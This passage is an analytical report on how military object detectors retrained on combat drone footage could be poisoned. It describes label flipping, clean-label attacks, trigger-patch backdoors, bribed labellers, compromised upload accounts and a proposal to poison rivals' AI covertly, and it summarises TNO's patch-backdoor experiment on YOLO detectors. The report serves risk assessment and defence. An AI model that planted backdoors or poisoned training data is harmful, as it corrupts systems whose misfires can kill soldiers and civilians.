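# Data poisoning risk when military AI is retrained on combat footage

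## How combat footage becomes a new targeting model

Data poisoning means deliberately influencing the data a machine-learning model learns from in order to change what the trained model does. An attacker doesn't need access to the finished model, only a way to get material into the training set, and how hard that is depends on where the data comes from. Military targeting models are unusual because much of their training data consists of pictures of the enemy. The enemy has some control over what those pictures show, since he chooses where to park his vehicles, what to cover them with and where to place decoys.

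Ukrainian forces have recorded the front from drones since 2022, and the Ukrainian government now lets companies train models on the recordings. Both armies keep changing their equipment and camouflage, so models get worse without updates, and developers retrain them on new footage. Each round of retraining could give the enemy another chance to influence what the model learns. How serious this risk is depends on who picks the frames, who labels them, how many there are, and how often developers retrain the model.

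### From the camera to the training set

Suppose a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone films a tree line near the front. Its camera takes about thirty frames (still images) a second, and one frame shows the back half of a Russian armoured vehicle under a net. The drone may be a commercial quadcopter flying low or a fixed-wing aircraft flying high, the camera may record daylight or heat, and the vehicle may fill a fifth of the picture or a dozen pixels. These differences matter because a model trained on one sort of picture tends to do badly on another.

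The crew's video goes to DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, which gathers reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and reconnaissance units and shows them on a shared digital map. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a component named Vezha handles the video, and Avengers, the defence ministry's AI system, searches it for targets. The basic tool for such a search is an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and labels it with a class ("tank", "truck", "person").

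The most detailed public account of the work behind Avengers is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for it. Several operators can watch one Vezha stream together and log what they notice, such as a tank's position or an artillery strike, attaching each entry to the map with a screenshot. The frame with the half-hidden vehicle may therefore carry a human note and a machine's guess before anyone considers it for training.

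Like DELTA, the non-profit Ukrainian system OCHI collects combat footage, taking in video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its makers built it in 2022 so that commanders could see nearby drone feeds side by side, and only later realised that the recordings were worth keeping. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters that OCHI had stored 2 million hours of video since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day. ThePrint carried the story as *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* no later than September 2025. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) gives the same 2 million hours for a portal that Ukraine opened to allies in March 2026. That figure is probably an old one repeated, since the archive would have grown in the months between. According to CSIS, companies also draw on footage from their own battlefield operations and open material from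 social media.

Almost none of this video ever reaches a model as training data. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones in the air, and much of what they film is empty field. Vezha's software ranks live streams by how much is happening in them, so reconnaissance flights over quiet ground rank last. After the flight, the team uses its computing power on the hardest footage, shot from high up or at low resolution, because people can read the clear low-altitude video themselves. Ukraine's main labelled collection holds 5 million frames, or about 46 hours of continuous video at thirty frames a second, while OCHI's archive holds 2 million hours. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the two archives are separate and nobody labels every consecutive frame. Still, people or software must choose which tiny part of the footage to use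 for training, and activity on the ground is one of the things that draws attention to a stream.

The next step is labelling. For an object detector, a label is the correct answer for one object in one frame, given as the coordinates of a box and the name of a class. A labeller opens the frame, draws a rectangle around the half-visible vehicle and picks a class from a list. He has to decide whether the box should cover only the visible part or the whole vehicle as he imagines it under the net, and whether a burnt-out hull still counts as a tank. If two labellers decide differently, the model is trained on inconsistent labels.

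In 2022 the Avengers team found no commercial product that could classify Russian equipment in drone video, so it had to build a training set before it could build a model. The ministry had too few people to label the footage, so volunteers and private companies helped. To keep the labels consistent, the team wrote standards covering image resolution, season, metadata and other factors. CSIS reports that Ukraine's resulting central collection, which the team calls a "universal military data set", is large enough to train accurate models and that developers can filter it into smaller sets for particular purposes.

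### Training, and why the models are small

Training begins with a detector that makes bad guesses. The software shows it a frame, compares its boxes and class names with the labels, and computes a number, the loss, which is large when the guess is far off. It then nudges the model's internal parameters in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats this over the whole set many times. If f stands for the detector, x for a frame and y for its labels, training looks for parameters that minimise the average

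L = (1/N) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + loss(f(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(f(x_N), y_N)],

where N is the number of frames. Each frame enters this average with a weight of 1/N. In a set of 5 million frames, one frame hardly counts. In a set of 5,000 it counts a thousand times as much. (Weight is not quite the same as influence. A frame unlike all the others can move the model further than one more picture of a common tank in an open field.)

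Developers usually fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, newer dataset. They take a detector that already recognises vehicles and train it on several thousand recent frames, so that it keeps most of its existing ability while adapting to new camouflage or a new camera. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers often begin with freely available computer-vision models because this is cheap and fast.

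They also prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because the model has to run on the drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100, and a computer in that price range cannot run a huge network on thirty frames a second. Specialized models can also be more accurate. The Avengers team found that a detector built for one kind of picture, such as video from one particular drone, did much better on drone footage than a single model meant to handle everything. CSIS reports this as operational experience and gives no test scores, but it fits how detectors generally behave. A small network has limited capacity, and one that doesn't have to process satellite images can use all of it for drone video. A small model with a small dataset is also quick to retrain when the battlefield changes.

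A drone manufacturer can ask the Avengers team for footage that matches its product's flight altitude, camera type and resolution, and train only on that footage. Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*, which relays a New York Times report from November 2026, describes a menu where developers choose a category, such as tanks in winter or trucks at night. The platform then assembles thousands or tens of thousands of images of that target type. A given model therefore learns from perhaps 1% or less of the 5 million frames. For poisoning risk, the size of that filtered set matters more than the size of the whole collection.

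### Testing, loading and drift

A trained model looks good on the frames it learned from, so developers test it on other frames. They use a held-out test set, which is labelled data kept out of training and used only to measure the model. The Avengers team built one, which CSIS calls a "validation dataset", whose content does not overlap with the main collection. For a model meant to detect a particular Russian tank, the test images show the tank in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net.

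A detector can make two kinds of error. A miss is a real vehicle that it fails to box, and a false alarm is a box around something that isn't a target. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds. A developer can raise recall by letting the model draw boxes more freely, but this also produces more false alarms, so judging a detector requires both numbers.

The best-known Ukrainian figure comes from *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, in which the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine claimed that the detection system in DELTA finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day and by night. A system with this recall would leave people to find the other 300 of every 1,000 targets. The ministry published no false-alarm rate and did not explain how it counted the missed targets, which somebody has to find by other means before recall can be calculated. Fakti.bg's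 *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, also relaying the New York Times, quotes the head of a company that trained a combat model on Ukrainian data as putting false signals below 5% "during training". He gave no miss rate, and performance during training is a weaker measure than performance on a held-out set. Both figures come from people with a product to promote, and although they may well be right, outsiders cannot check them.

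If the model passes, it goes into service in one of two ways. It can run in DELTA, where it marks targets in incoming video for human analysts. DELTA is cloud-based, so its engineers can replace a model for every user at once. The model can also run on the computer of a drone, a ground robot or an unmanned boat, but then someone has to load the new file onto each machine or into each module before it ships. The ministry describes two common uses on drones. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself through the last stretch. In the other, the drone flies to an assigned area and looks for targets itself. Most AI-equipped drones still need a person to confirm the target before a strike, although Fakti.bg reports that Russia and Ukraine have each used a limited number that do not.

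The new model's flights produce new video, which is used to retrain it. Retraining is necessary because of drift, the loss of accuracy that sets in when the battlefield no longer looks like the training data. The Avengers team ran into drift in 2022, before it had a drone dataset. It had collected video from fixed cameras along major roads and trained models to recognise Russian equipment on the move. Then Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, the columns stopped driving past the cameras, and the models became much less useful. The team turned to drone footage, where the angles, resolutions and object sizes were all different, and started labelling again. Later drift has been smaller, caused by decoys, camouflage and nets, and CSIS cites these countermeasures as the reason engineers keep retraining.

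### Ukraine's platforms

Avengers began as a volunteer project in 2022 and grew into a team within the ministry's DELTA project. The ministry has said the system spots 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. For several years the army's own analysts were its main users, though vetted developers could train models on selected parts of its data. In 2026 the government made this kind of access a standing arrangement on two platforms.

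The first was Brave1 Dataroom, named after Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, reported its launch in January 2026. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, it runs on software from the American company Palantir and opened with daylight and thermal images of aerial targets, mainly the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. Service members collected the images. Companies can train, test and validate their own models there, mainly for interceptor drones that find and hit other drones without a pilot. *Development of interceptor drones*, a news item from June 2026, reported that more than 100 companies had access.

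Avengers Labs also covers the ground war. A cabinet resolution of March 2026 set the terms of admission, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs* reported the opening to Ukrainian companies in August. The platform holds the 5 million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA, showing tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aerial targets. Some reports, including both that relayed the New York Times story, refer in places to 5 million videos, but the ministry counts frames, which amount to far less footage. The ministry also says that the detection system trained on this dataset processes more than 100,000 drone video streams every month. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) reported that by late September more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training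 models on the platform and three of the resulting products were already in combat use. Britain and Denmark have since become its first foreign partners.

In November 2026 the ministry announced that it would merge the two platforms. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* reports that Dataroom then had more than 130 companies, with more than 1,000 models among them for intercepting aerial targets. According to the article, the merger should shorten the path from analyzing combat video to updating guidance and recognition software.

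### How often anyone retrains

The whole argument about fast retraining depends on the retraining cycle, the time from collecting new footage to fielding a model trained on it. People who write about the drone war often put this at weeks. There is much less published evidence for that estimate than its frequent use suggests, and a good part of the evidence is not about models.

The main source on Russia is CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026). The only American evidence is a report by UNITED24 Media that Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, has added more than 500,000 hours of labelled Ukrainian combat footage to a training library for defence contractors. For Ukraine, Інше ТВ's *Україна представила свій бойовий технологічний досвід на NATO Edge 26* (2026) covers what the ministry told a NATO technology conference in November.

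| Developer or system | Reported interval | What it concerns | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian makers of target-recognition software | "frequently"; no number | vision models | CSIS |
| Zvook, Ukraine | about a week | collecting sounds for an acoustic model | CSIS |
| ZIR, Ukraine | several weeks to a month | fitting a hardware kit to a new drone type | CSIS |
| Avengers Labs, Ukraine | "regularly"; no number | the dataset | LB.ua |
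| DELTA, Ukraine | updates without a shutdown; no number | the platform's software | Інше ТВ |
| Mushtra-E, Russia | automated cycle; no number | vision models | CSIS |
| Lancet, Russia | apparently retrained; no number | vision models | CSIS |
| Enabled Intelligence, United States | none | supply of labelled footage | UNITED24 Media |

Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles across about 20,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, is the only entry with a number related to a model. When a new type of weapon appears, the team needs roughly a week to record enough of its sound for training, after which it upgrades the software of all the stations remotely. This is good evidence that a Ukrainian team can respond to a new threat quickly, but it concerns sound rather than footage, and the week covers only data collection, not training, testing or rollout. The week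 is also a reaction time to a new weapon, so it is weak evidence about any regular retraining schedule.

The other references to "weeks" in CSIS's Ukrainian paper are about hardware. ZIR, a company that sells a targeting kit, needs several weeks to a month to fit it to a new drone design. CSIS also writes that an adversary can copy a hardware design in a matter of weeks. These figures are easy to misapply to AI models.

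No document yet supports the claim that Ukrainian developers retrain their vision models every few weeks. The ministry's announcements of Dataroom and Avengers Labs give no interval, and CSIS says only "frequently". The ministry promises that Avengers Labs will shorten development and testing, but doesn't say how long either takes now or will take. The thousand interception models average about eight per company in the ten months after Dataroom opened, but nobody has said how many are successive versions of one model and how many are experiments that never flew, so the total is little help in estimating how often models are retrained.

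The claim is not implausible, though, because fine-tuning a small detector on a few thousand frames usually takes only hours on one good graphics card. It takes longer to pick and label the frames, test the result and get the new file onto machines that may be in a trench. Companies that depend on Avengers Labs also have to wait for the data. LB.ua and *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) both report that the platform anonymises its data and delays passing it on, so as not to endanger soldiers. Neither gives the length of the delay, but better engineering cannot make these companies' retraining cycles any shorter than that. Units and companies that train on their own recordings avoid this delay, so the shortest cycles, if they exist, are likely to be found outside the central platforms, probably with fewer people checking the data.

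The Russian company Kronshtadt markets Mushtra-E, a system for rapidly retraining a military drone's neural networks. It automates the entire cycle, from taking in and validating new imagery to retraining the model and sending it back to the aircraft. It comes in versions for permanent airbases, field units and air force headquarters. Its designers restricted the inputs to trusted datasets from the user's own platforms, which CSIS explains partly as a security measure. It is unclear whether anyone uses the system in combat. CSIS found no public confirmation of the current status of Kronshtadt's AI software, and by August 2025 industry observers saw the company heading for bankruptcy.

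CSIS infers from reported upgrades to the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, that its maker, ZALA Aero, retrained the drone's neural networks on larger and better datasets. Another attack drone, the V2U, reportedly carries YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025, but none in those from October and November. Without an outside link, a drone can only receive a new model before launch. The modems were dropped within about four months, which gives some indication of how quickly Russian hardware changes but not of how often the detector is updated.

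Much of Russia's mass-produced AI may never be retrained on combat footage. The Molniya, a cheap foam-and-plywood attack drone, uses machine vision to follow a high-contrast moving object after the operator locks onto it. It had about 2,200 reported launches in September 2025, compared with about 400 for the Lancet. The Molniya's tracker does not classify what it follows, so it has no learned category such as "tank" for false examples to corrupt, although the enemy can still try to fool it in flight. The poisoning argument applies only to systems that learn classes from battlefield images, which are a subset of "AI drones".

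Estimates of that group's size differ. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the widespread use of recognition and guidance modules in Russian drones to 2024. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale, and added that Russia lacked a shared data system comparable to DELTA. The accounts differ partly because some writers count a module that only follows a locked target as AI and others do not. Ukraine's numbers have since risen, and by June 2026 the ministry spoke of hundreds of AI and computer-vision systems at the front.

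### An illustrative unit

No army publishes the size of one unit's training set or how fast it grows, so the example here uses invented numbers that don't estimate any real unit. A hypothetical drone unit has 50,000 labelled frames, adds 5,000 new ones every two weeks, and retrains its model each time. The 50,000 frames equal 1% of the Avengers Labs collection and fit the "tens of thousands" of images that developers reportedly use for one target type. The 5,000 new frames would make up less than three minutes of continuous video. The two-week interval is the least certain number, a guess that allows one week for collecting data, as at Zvook, and another for everything else.

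Over a year the unit goes through 26 updates and labels 130,000 new frames. Each new batch's share of the training data depends on what the unit does with its old frames. If it trains on all of them along with the new ones, the first batch makes up 5,000 of 55,000 frames, or 9.1%, and the last batch of the year makes up 2.8% of 180,000. If it drops the oldest 5,000 frames at each update to keep up with the front, every batch makes up 10%, and none of the original frames remain after 20 weeks. If it fine-tunes the previous model on the new frames alone, the batch is 100% of the training data for that round, and each frame has eleven times the weight it would have among the 55,000.

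## What counts as poisoning when the enemy is in the picture

Specialists define data poisoning narrowly. If the term covered everything the enemy does in front of a camera, it would apply to all combat footage and be useless. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), defines data poisoning as the intentional manipulation of training data to subvert what a model learns. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, describes it as the deliberate injection of crafted malicious samples into a training set.

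"Injection" describes what a hacker does better than what an army does when it is being filmed, because on the battlefield the defender collects the frames. The broader definition from the previous section, deliberate influence on the data, covers both. A frame counts as poison only if the enemy affected it in order to change the model. If he had some other reason, such as hiding a truck from a pilot, the frame is adversary-influenced data but not poison.

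### How poisoning differs from evasion, drift and error

Poisoning changes some of the frames or labels in the training set, or changes which frames enter it, so that training produces different parameters. Evasion happens after training and changes only the finished model's input, not its parameters, for instance when the enemy paints a truck so that a drone overhead fails to detect it. Zhao and colleagues likewise distinguish attacks in the training phase from attacks in the test phase.

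Poisoning and evasion are easy to confuse. In a well-known experiment, researchers used stickers to make vision models read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The models had gone through ordinary training, so this was evasion, but Hershkovitz cites it to show how a physical object can set off a hidden fault in a poisoned model. The two also need different remedies. Adding pictures of stickered signs to the training set is a sensible response to evasion, but if someone is poisoning the data, more pictures from the same source could make the problem worse.

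Drift can occur without an attacker or bad data. An honest label error is an accidental wrong label on a good frame. Ordinary deception targets a person or a weapon today, whereas poisoning targets a model that may not exist yet. Several of these problems look the same because in each case the detector finds fewer vehicles than it used to. Hershkovitz warns that poisoned military forecasting models would fail in ways that look like natural drift. A unit that mistook poisoning for drift would probably retrain on its newest footage, which might be the source of the poison.

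### What an attacker can aim for

Researchers usually sort poisoning by its goal. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy across all classes, so the detector misses more objects or raises more false alarms. A targeted attack lowers accuracy on one class, such as air-defence launchers, but not on others. A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present. A model with a backdoor might detect launchers reliably unless they carry a certain painted symbol.

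*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, studies poisoning attacks on military vehicle detectors. It points out that a detector can fail in more ways than a model that only names what is in a picture, because it also has to place boxes around objects. An attacker might want the detector to name the wrong class, put a box in the wrong place, draw far too many boxes, or draw none.

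They also argue that if poisoning made a detector fail completely on one class, developers would notice during testing. If developers test thoroughly, this is a good reason to expect backdoors rather than crude attacks on a whole class. Hershkovitz describes an intermediate kind of attack, which targets a subpopulation, a slice of the data on which the model does badly while its overall score stays high. For a tank detector, the slice might be tanks under one kind of net at dusk. The enemy would need no special symbol, and the failures would barely lower the score on a test set with only a few such pictures.

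The other common way to sort attacks is by what the attacker changes. In label flipping, he changes only the label, so a frame of a tank is labeled "truck". In a clean-label attack, he alters the picture but the label stays correct, which makes the frame hard to catch by checking labels. Zhao and colleagues add a third group, in which he changes both the picture and the label or fabricates the whole sample, and they place most backdoors there.

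Much of the clean-label research assumes that an attacker can add faint digital noise to an image. Liezenga and colleagues consider this unrealistic for armed forces, which protect their data and cameras, and think a printed patch on a vehicle is more plausible. They may be too confident about that protection. It is fair to assume it in a closed laboratory, but volunteers who label frames and thousands of front-line crews with commercial quadcopters are harder to secure. Their focus on physical objects still makes sense, because an army can put a patch on its own truck without breaking into the enemy's systems.

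### Decoys, camouflage and other hard cases

An enemy can affect the scene in front of the camera, the image file, the label, and the selection of frames for the training set. The difficult cases differ mainly in which of these he controls. He could also tamper with a pretrained model that the developer downloads, but that is an attack on the model rather than on combat footage.

| Case | What the enemy controls | Label | Is it poisoning? | Does intent change the defender's response? |
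|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy labelled as a real tank | scene | wrong | only if he meant to affect training | little: correct the label |
| Decoy labelled as a decoy | scene | right | only if he meant to affect training | little: keep the frame |
| New camouflage pattern | scene | right | usually not; it is evasion | little: collect more examples |
| Staged video on social media | scene, file, part of the selection | up to the developer | if he made it for developers to find | somewhat: distrust the source |
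| Bribed labeller | label | wrong | yes | yes: recheck all his work |
| Careless labeller | nothing | wrong | no | no: correct the labels |
| Compromised upload account | file, selection, sometimes the notes | right or wrong | if he meant to affect training | yes: recheck every upload |

Armies build decoys to draw fire, and if one is labeled "tank" in a training set, that is usually a side effect. The enemy controlled only the scene, but his decoy fooled the annotator, so the frame has the same kind of wrong label that a label-flipping attack would produce. A detector trained on such frames will probably mark more decoys as tanks, which helps the decoys draw fire.

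A decoy mislabelled as a tank can do more damage in retraining if it fooled the labeller but not the existing detector. Training changes the model most on frames where its prediction is far from the label. If the detector already classifies the decoy as a tank, its prediction matches the label and the frame changes the model very little. If a cruder decoy fools only a tired labeller, training pushes the model towards classifying plywood shapes as tanks. This follows from how training works, not from a published experiment on decoys.

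A correctly labeled decoy is normally useful because it teaches the detector what to ignore. But the enemy chose which decoys to deploy, so it can still influence what the model learns. If all the decoys in the training set are inflatables with sagging barrels, the detector may learn to reject those and still mistake better decoys for real tanks. It may also reject real tanks that resemble decoys.

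Russia has recently camouflaged trucks on the roads behind its front. In late May 2026, Ukrainian channels published pictures of Russian KamAZ and Ural trucks in black-and-white stripes, according to Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026). The stripes were apparently meant for drones such as the American-made Hornet. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays The Telegraph, reports that developers trained the Hornet on thousands of hours of video of Russian vehicles. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, says the paint takes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images. He expects developers to retrain on thousands of images of striped trucks, after which the Russians can change the pattern and restart the cycle. Later pictures already show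 a truck with swirls.

By the definition, this is evasion followed by drift. It isn't clear that the stripes work. Libertad Digital notes that they make trucks more visible to people and that paint doesn't affect thermal cameras, and Vesti.bg quotes the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express as expecting little effect while a human operator picks the target. An older trick has better testimony behind it. Russia covered the wings of its Tu-95MS bombers with tyres in 2023, and officials at US Central Command later said, according to Libertad Digital, that the tyres confused the computer vision of Ukrainian cruise missiles. That computer vision had already been trained, so this was also evasion.

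Camouflage still matters to poisoning because it forces the developer to collect new data quickly and from few sources. At thirty frames a second, 3,000 frames is 100 seconds of video, which could all show the same two or three trucks. Whoever painted those trucks would have determined nearly everything the model learns about the new pattern. Nobody could tell from the footage why he painted them. The frames are adversary-influenced data if he only wanted the trucks to survive the drive, but they are poison if he wanted Ukraine to train on them and then changed the design on the rest of the fleet.

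Staged video on social media gives the enemy more control. He arranges the scene, edits the file, decides when to post it and may suggest a label in the caption, but he cannot make a developer download it. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies use open material from social media, and Russians also learn from their opponent's footage. The news agency RBC-Ukraine relayed a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic about a small team of Russian freelancers. They had trained a drone's vision on combat video, some of it apparently made by Ukraine, with targets divided into "ours" and "theirs". Nothing suggests that Ukraine had doctored the video, but the case shows that some developers will train on footage their enemy has published. The enemy could make faint digital changes to those files before posting them, which he could not do to footage from the developer's own drone.

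A bribed labeller and a careless one can write the same wrong label, but only the bribed one is poisoning the data. Carelessness is common in paid online work. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, where 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. He also reports that malicious labellers mix correct labels with false ones to avoid notice. Careless mistakes tend to scatter across classes, while a bribed labeller's should cluster in the classes the briber chose. But a labeller who sincerely misunderstands the instructions will also make consistent mistakes.

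An enemy who takes over an upload account can choose which files to submit. In a system like DELTA, where operators attach notes to screenshots, the enemy might also write the notes that guide the labeller. RBC-Ukraine, again citing Anthropic, says that groups linked to Russia increasingly use AI to send phishing messages to Ukrainian soldiers and break into WhatsApp accounts. There is no evidence that anyone has used a stolen account to reach a training set. An intruder might also have another purpose, such as putting a false tank on the commander's map, and the false tank could later enter the training data without anyone having planned it.

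The loss formula has no term for intent, so a given wrong label does the same damage whether it was deliberate or accidental. Intent still matters to the defender because an attacker, unlike an accident, may avoid the cases that the test set covers and use a method more often once it has worked. A unit that finds a bribed labeller therefore has to recheck his correct-looking labels as well, while a unit that finds a mislabelled decoy can usually just fix the frame.

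### The case for poisoning as a weapon

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, makes the most direct proposal in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). He wants the United States to poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia through covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a finding by the president and notice to Congress. The poisoning would start in peacetime, so that the rival's reconnaissance and targeting models are already unreliable when fighting begins.

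Conti thinks the surest way to poison a rival's model is to recruit an engineer inside the programme, though he also calls this the hardest and riskiest. Otherwise he favours small distortions that build up over time, and backdoors that stay inactive until needed. He suggests combining poisoned reconnaissance data with camouflage and decoys, so that the model's bias and the deception in the field reinforce each other. The operation can be worthwhile even if it doesn't fool the model every time, because a rival who stops trusting his targeting software may go back to slower human decisions.

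He is more careful about the effect than his title suggests. He rejects the claim that poisoning would "ensure misidentification" and says only that it "may statistically increase the likelihood" of it. He also sees a political risk, since a rival whose poisoned system kills civilians could blame the United States.

Hershkovitz argues in his memorandum that an attacker doesn't have to break into a classified network if he can put corrupted material where the developers will collect it. Planting this material takes fewer resources than screening it out. A well-made poison doesn't lower ordinary test scores, and any failures it causes look like drift. In military systems, he expects poisoning to lead to missed enemy forces and fire on friendly troops. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* adds that the damage may spread beyond the targeting system the attacker meant to corrupt,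 causing economic losses, civilian harm and escalation.

This case is arguably stronger for combat footage than either writer suggests. Conti's scenario requires a spy and Hershkovitz is mostly concerned with public datasets, but an army that is filmed every day already supplies its opponent with training images. That army can try something, watch how the drones behave, and try something else, more often and more easily than most other attackers could.

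The case also has weaknesses. Conti writes that human-enabled poisoning is "not hypothetical", but his evidence is that over ninety percent of Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay there. That may show access to people, but not poisoning. Hershkovitz cites Conti for several of his claims about military systems, so the two sources are not independent. Hershkovitz also says that many detection tools do barely better than chance against realistic amounts of poison, but the study he cites tested models that write computer code. And an army that controls only the scene being filmed has much less precise control over the data than the attackers in most experiments, who edit files and labels as they like. Even with that freedom, Liezenga and colleagues had to poison a large share of the data.

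### Has it happened?

A brief news search found no confirmed poisoning of a fielded military model. The search did not cover AI incident databases, so this result is provisional.

The people with most reason to cite a military case don't have one either. Conti gives none. Hershkovitz presents four real-world cases, and none involves a military model:

- Users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages in 2016.
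- Researchers showed in 2023 that they could poison Wikipedia snapshots and LAION, a large image collection.
- The pro-Russian Pravda network placed more than 1,900 links across 44 language editions of Wikipedia.
- Researchers corrupted a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, in a 2018 study.

The Wikipedia and warfarin cases were research demonstrations. Only Tay and Pravda involved real adversaries, and both concerned chatbots or the text that chatbots learn from. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, an article promoting a defence conference, claims that adversaries are looking for ways to corrupt defence data, but its examples are laboratory experiments and Pravda. *The Data Is the Target* recounts how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that the ship carried nuclear components for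 Iran. This dangerous mistake involved mixed data, but the article doesn't say that anyone planted the data.

An army that found a backdoor in its targeting model would probably keep quiet, and so would the attacker. A poisoning that nobody noticed would go unreported. The lack of reported cases therefore doesn't show that nobody has tried. Without a record of attacks, estimates of the risk have to come from experiments and from reasoning about the data pipeline.

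### The argument in premises

The claim that fast retraining on combat footage is a serious poisoning risk combines six premises:

1. **The enemy can get data into the training set.** For the scene this is close to certain, since he is in the footage. For files and labels he needs access or luck.
2. **Enough of it gets in to change the model.** A few odd frames among thousands may do nothing, and the amount needed depends on the kind of attack.
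3. **The effect lasts.** It has to survive until the enemy can use it, and perhaps through later rounds of training on clean frames.
4. **Pooling spreads it.** CNews, relaying Reuters, reported in March 2026 that Ukraine offers allies continuously updated datasets, so a bad batch could reach developers who never saw where it came from.
5. **The checks that fit into the retraining cycle miss it.** These include checks on provenance, the record of where data came from and who handled it, as well as tests of the finished model.
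6. **The expected harm exceeds that of slower updates.** An old model also costs lives if it cannot recognise this month's camouflage.

The argument doesn't need all of these assumptions. If the effect lasts for only one update, an enemy who times his attack well can still benefit, and if units don't pool data, poisoning can still harm one of them. But the argument fails if too little poisoned data gets in to matter or if the checks catch it. The comparison with slower updates is the hardest part to establish, because a unit that retrains every three months may train on the same frames as one that retrains every two weeks. The longer wait helps only if people use it to inspect the footage and know what to look for.

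## How much poisoned data an attack needs

Published figures for the share of training data an attacker must poison range from less than 0.001% to well over half. The low figure comes from language models and the high ones from object detectors, and none of the experiments used combat footage. How far the results apply to the battlefield depends on what each experiment allowed the attacker to do and on whether a larger training set would have made the attack harder.

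### TNO's test on military vehicles

The closest published test is the attack part of TNO's AutoDetect study. Liezenga and colleagues gathered 1,456 images from public online sources and labelled 2,438 objects in them as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. They then fine-tuned two ready-made object detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on these images for 30 passes. A Ukrainian developer who fine-tunes a free model on a few thousand frames does something similar.

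The researchers poisoned the training set by pasting a small colourful square (the patch) into the top-left corner of a share of the images and relabelling every object in those images as "military truck". This was meant to teach the detectors to call every vehicle a truck when the patch was present. They tested each detector on clean images and on images that all carried the patch. The attack success rate is the share of attempts on patched images in which the detector wrongly output "truck".

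For the clean images they reported the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the detector's answers that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector with 90% precision and 70% recall scores about 79. The score is high only if both numbers are high.

The team tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide, in images 320 pixels wide. The ranges below cover all nine, and the averages are simple means of the published values.

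| Detector | Poisoned share | Attack success rate | Average success | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 21.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 42.6% | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 7.6% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 23.1% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 42.7% | 64.6–76.7 |

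The attack's highest success rate, 52.2%, took the largest patch and a 40% share of poisoned data. The detector's F1 score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5, so any developer who tested the model would know something was wrong. At a 30% share, the highest success rate was 39.4%, but this looks like a fluke because it came from the smallest patch and the next best result at that share was 24.0%. At a 20% share, the attack almost never worked.

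### Did the patch do anything?

Liezenga and colleagues doubt that the patch caused the errors, because their poisoned detectors also called vehicles trucks in clean images, often at least as frequently as in patched ones. They suspect that training on the wrong labels made the detectors mistake tanks and cars in general for trucks.

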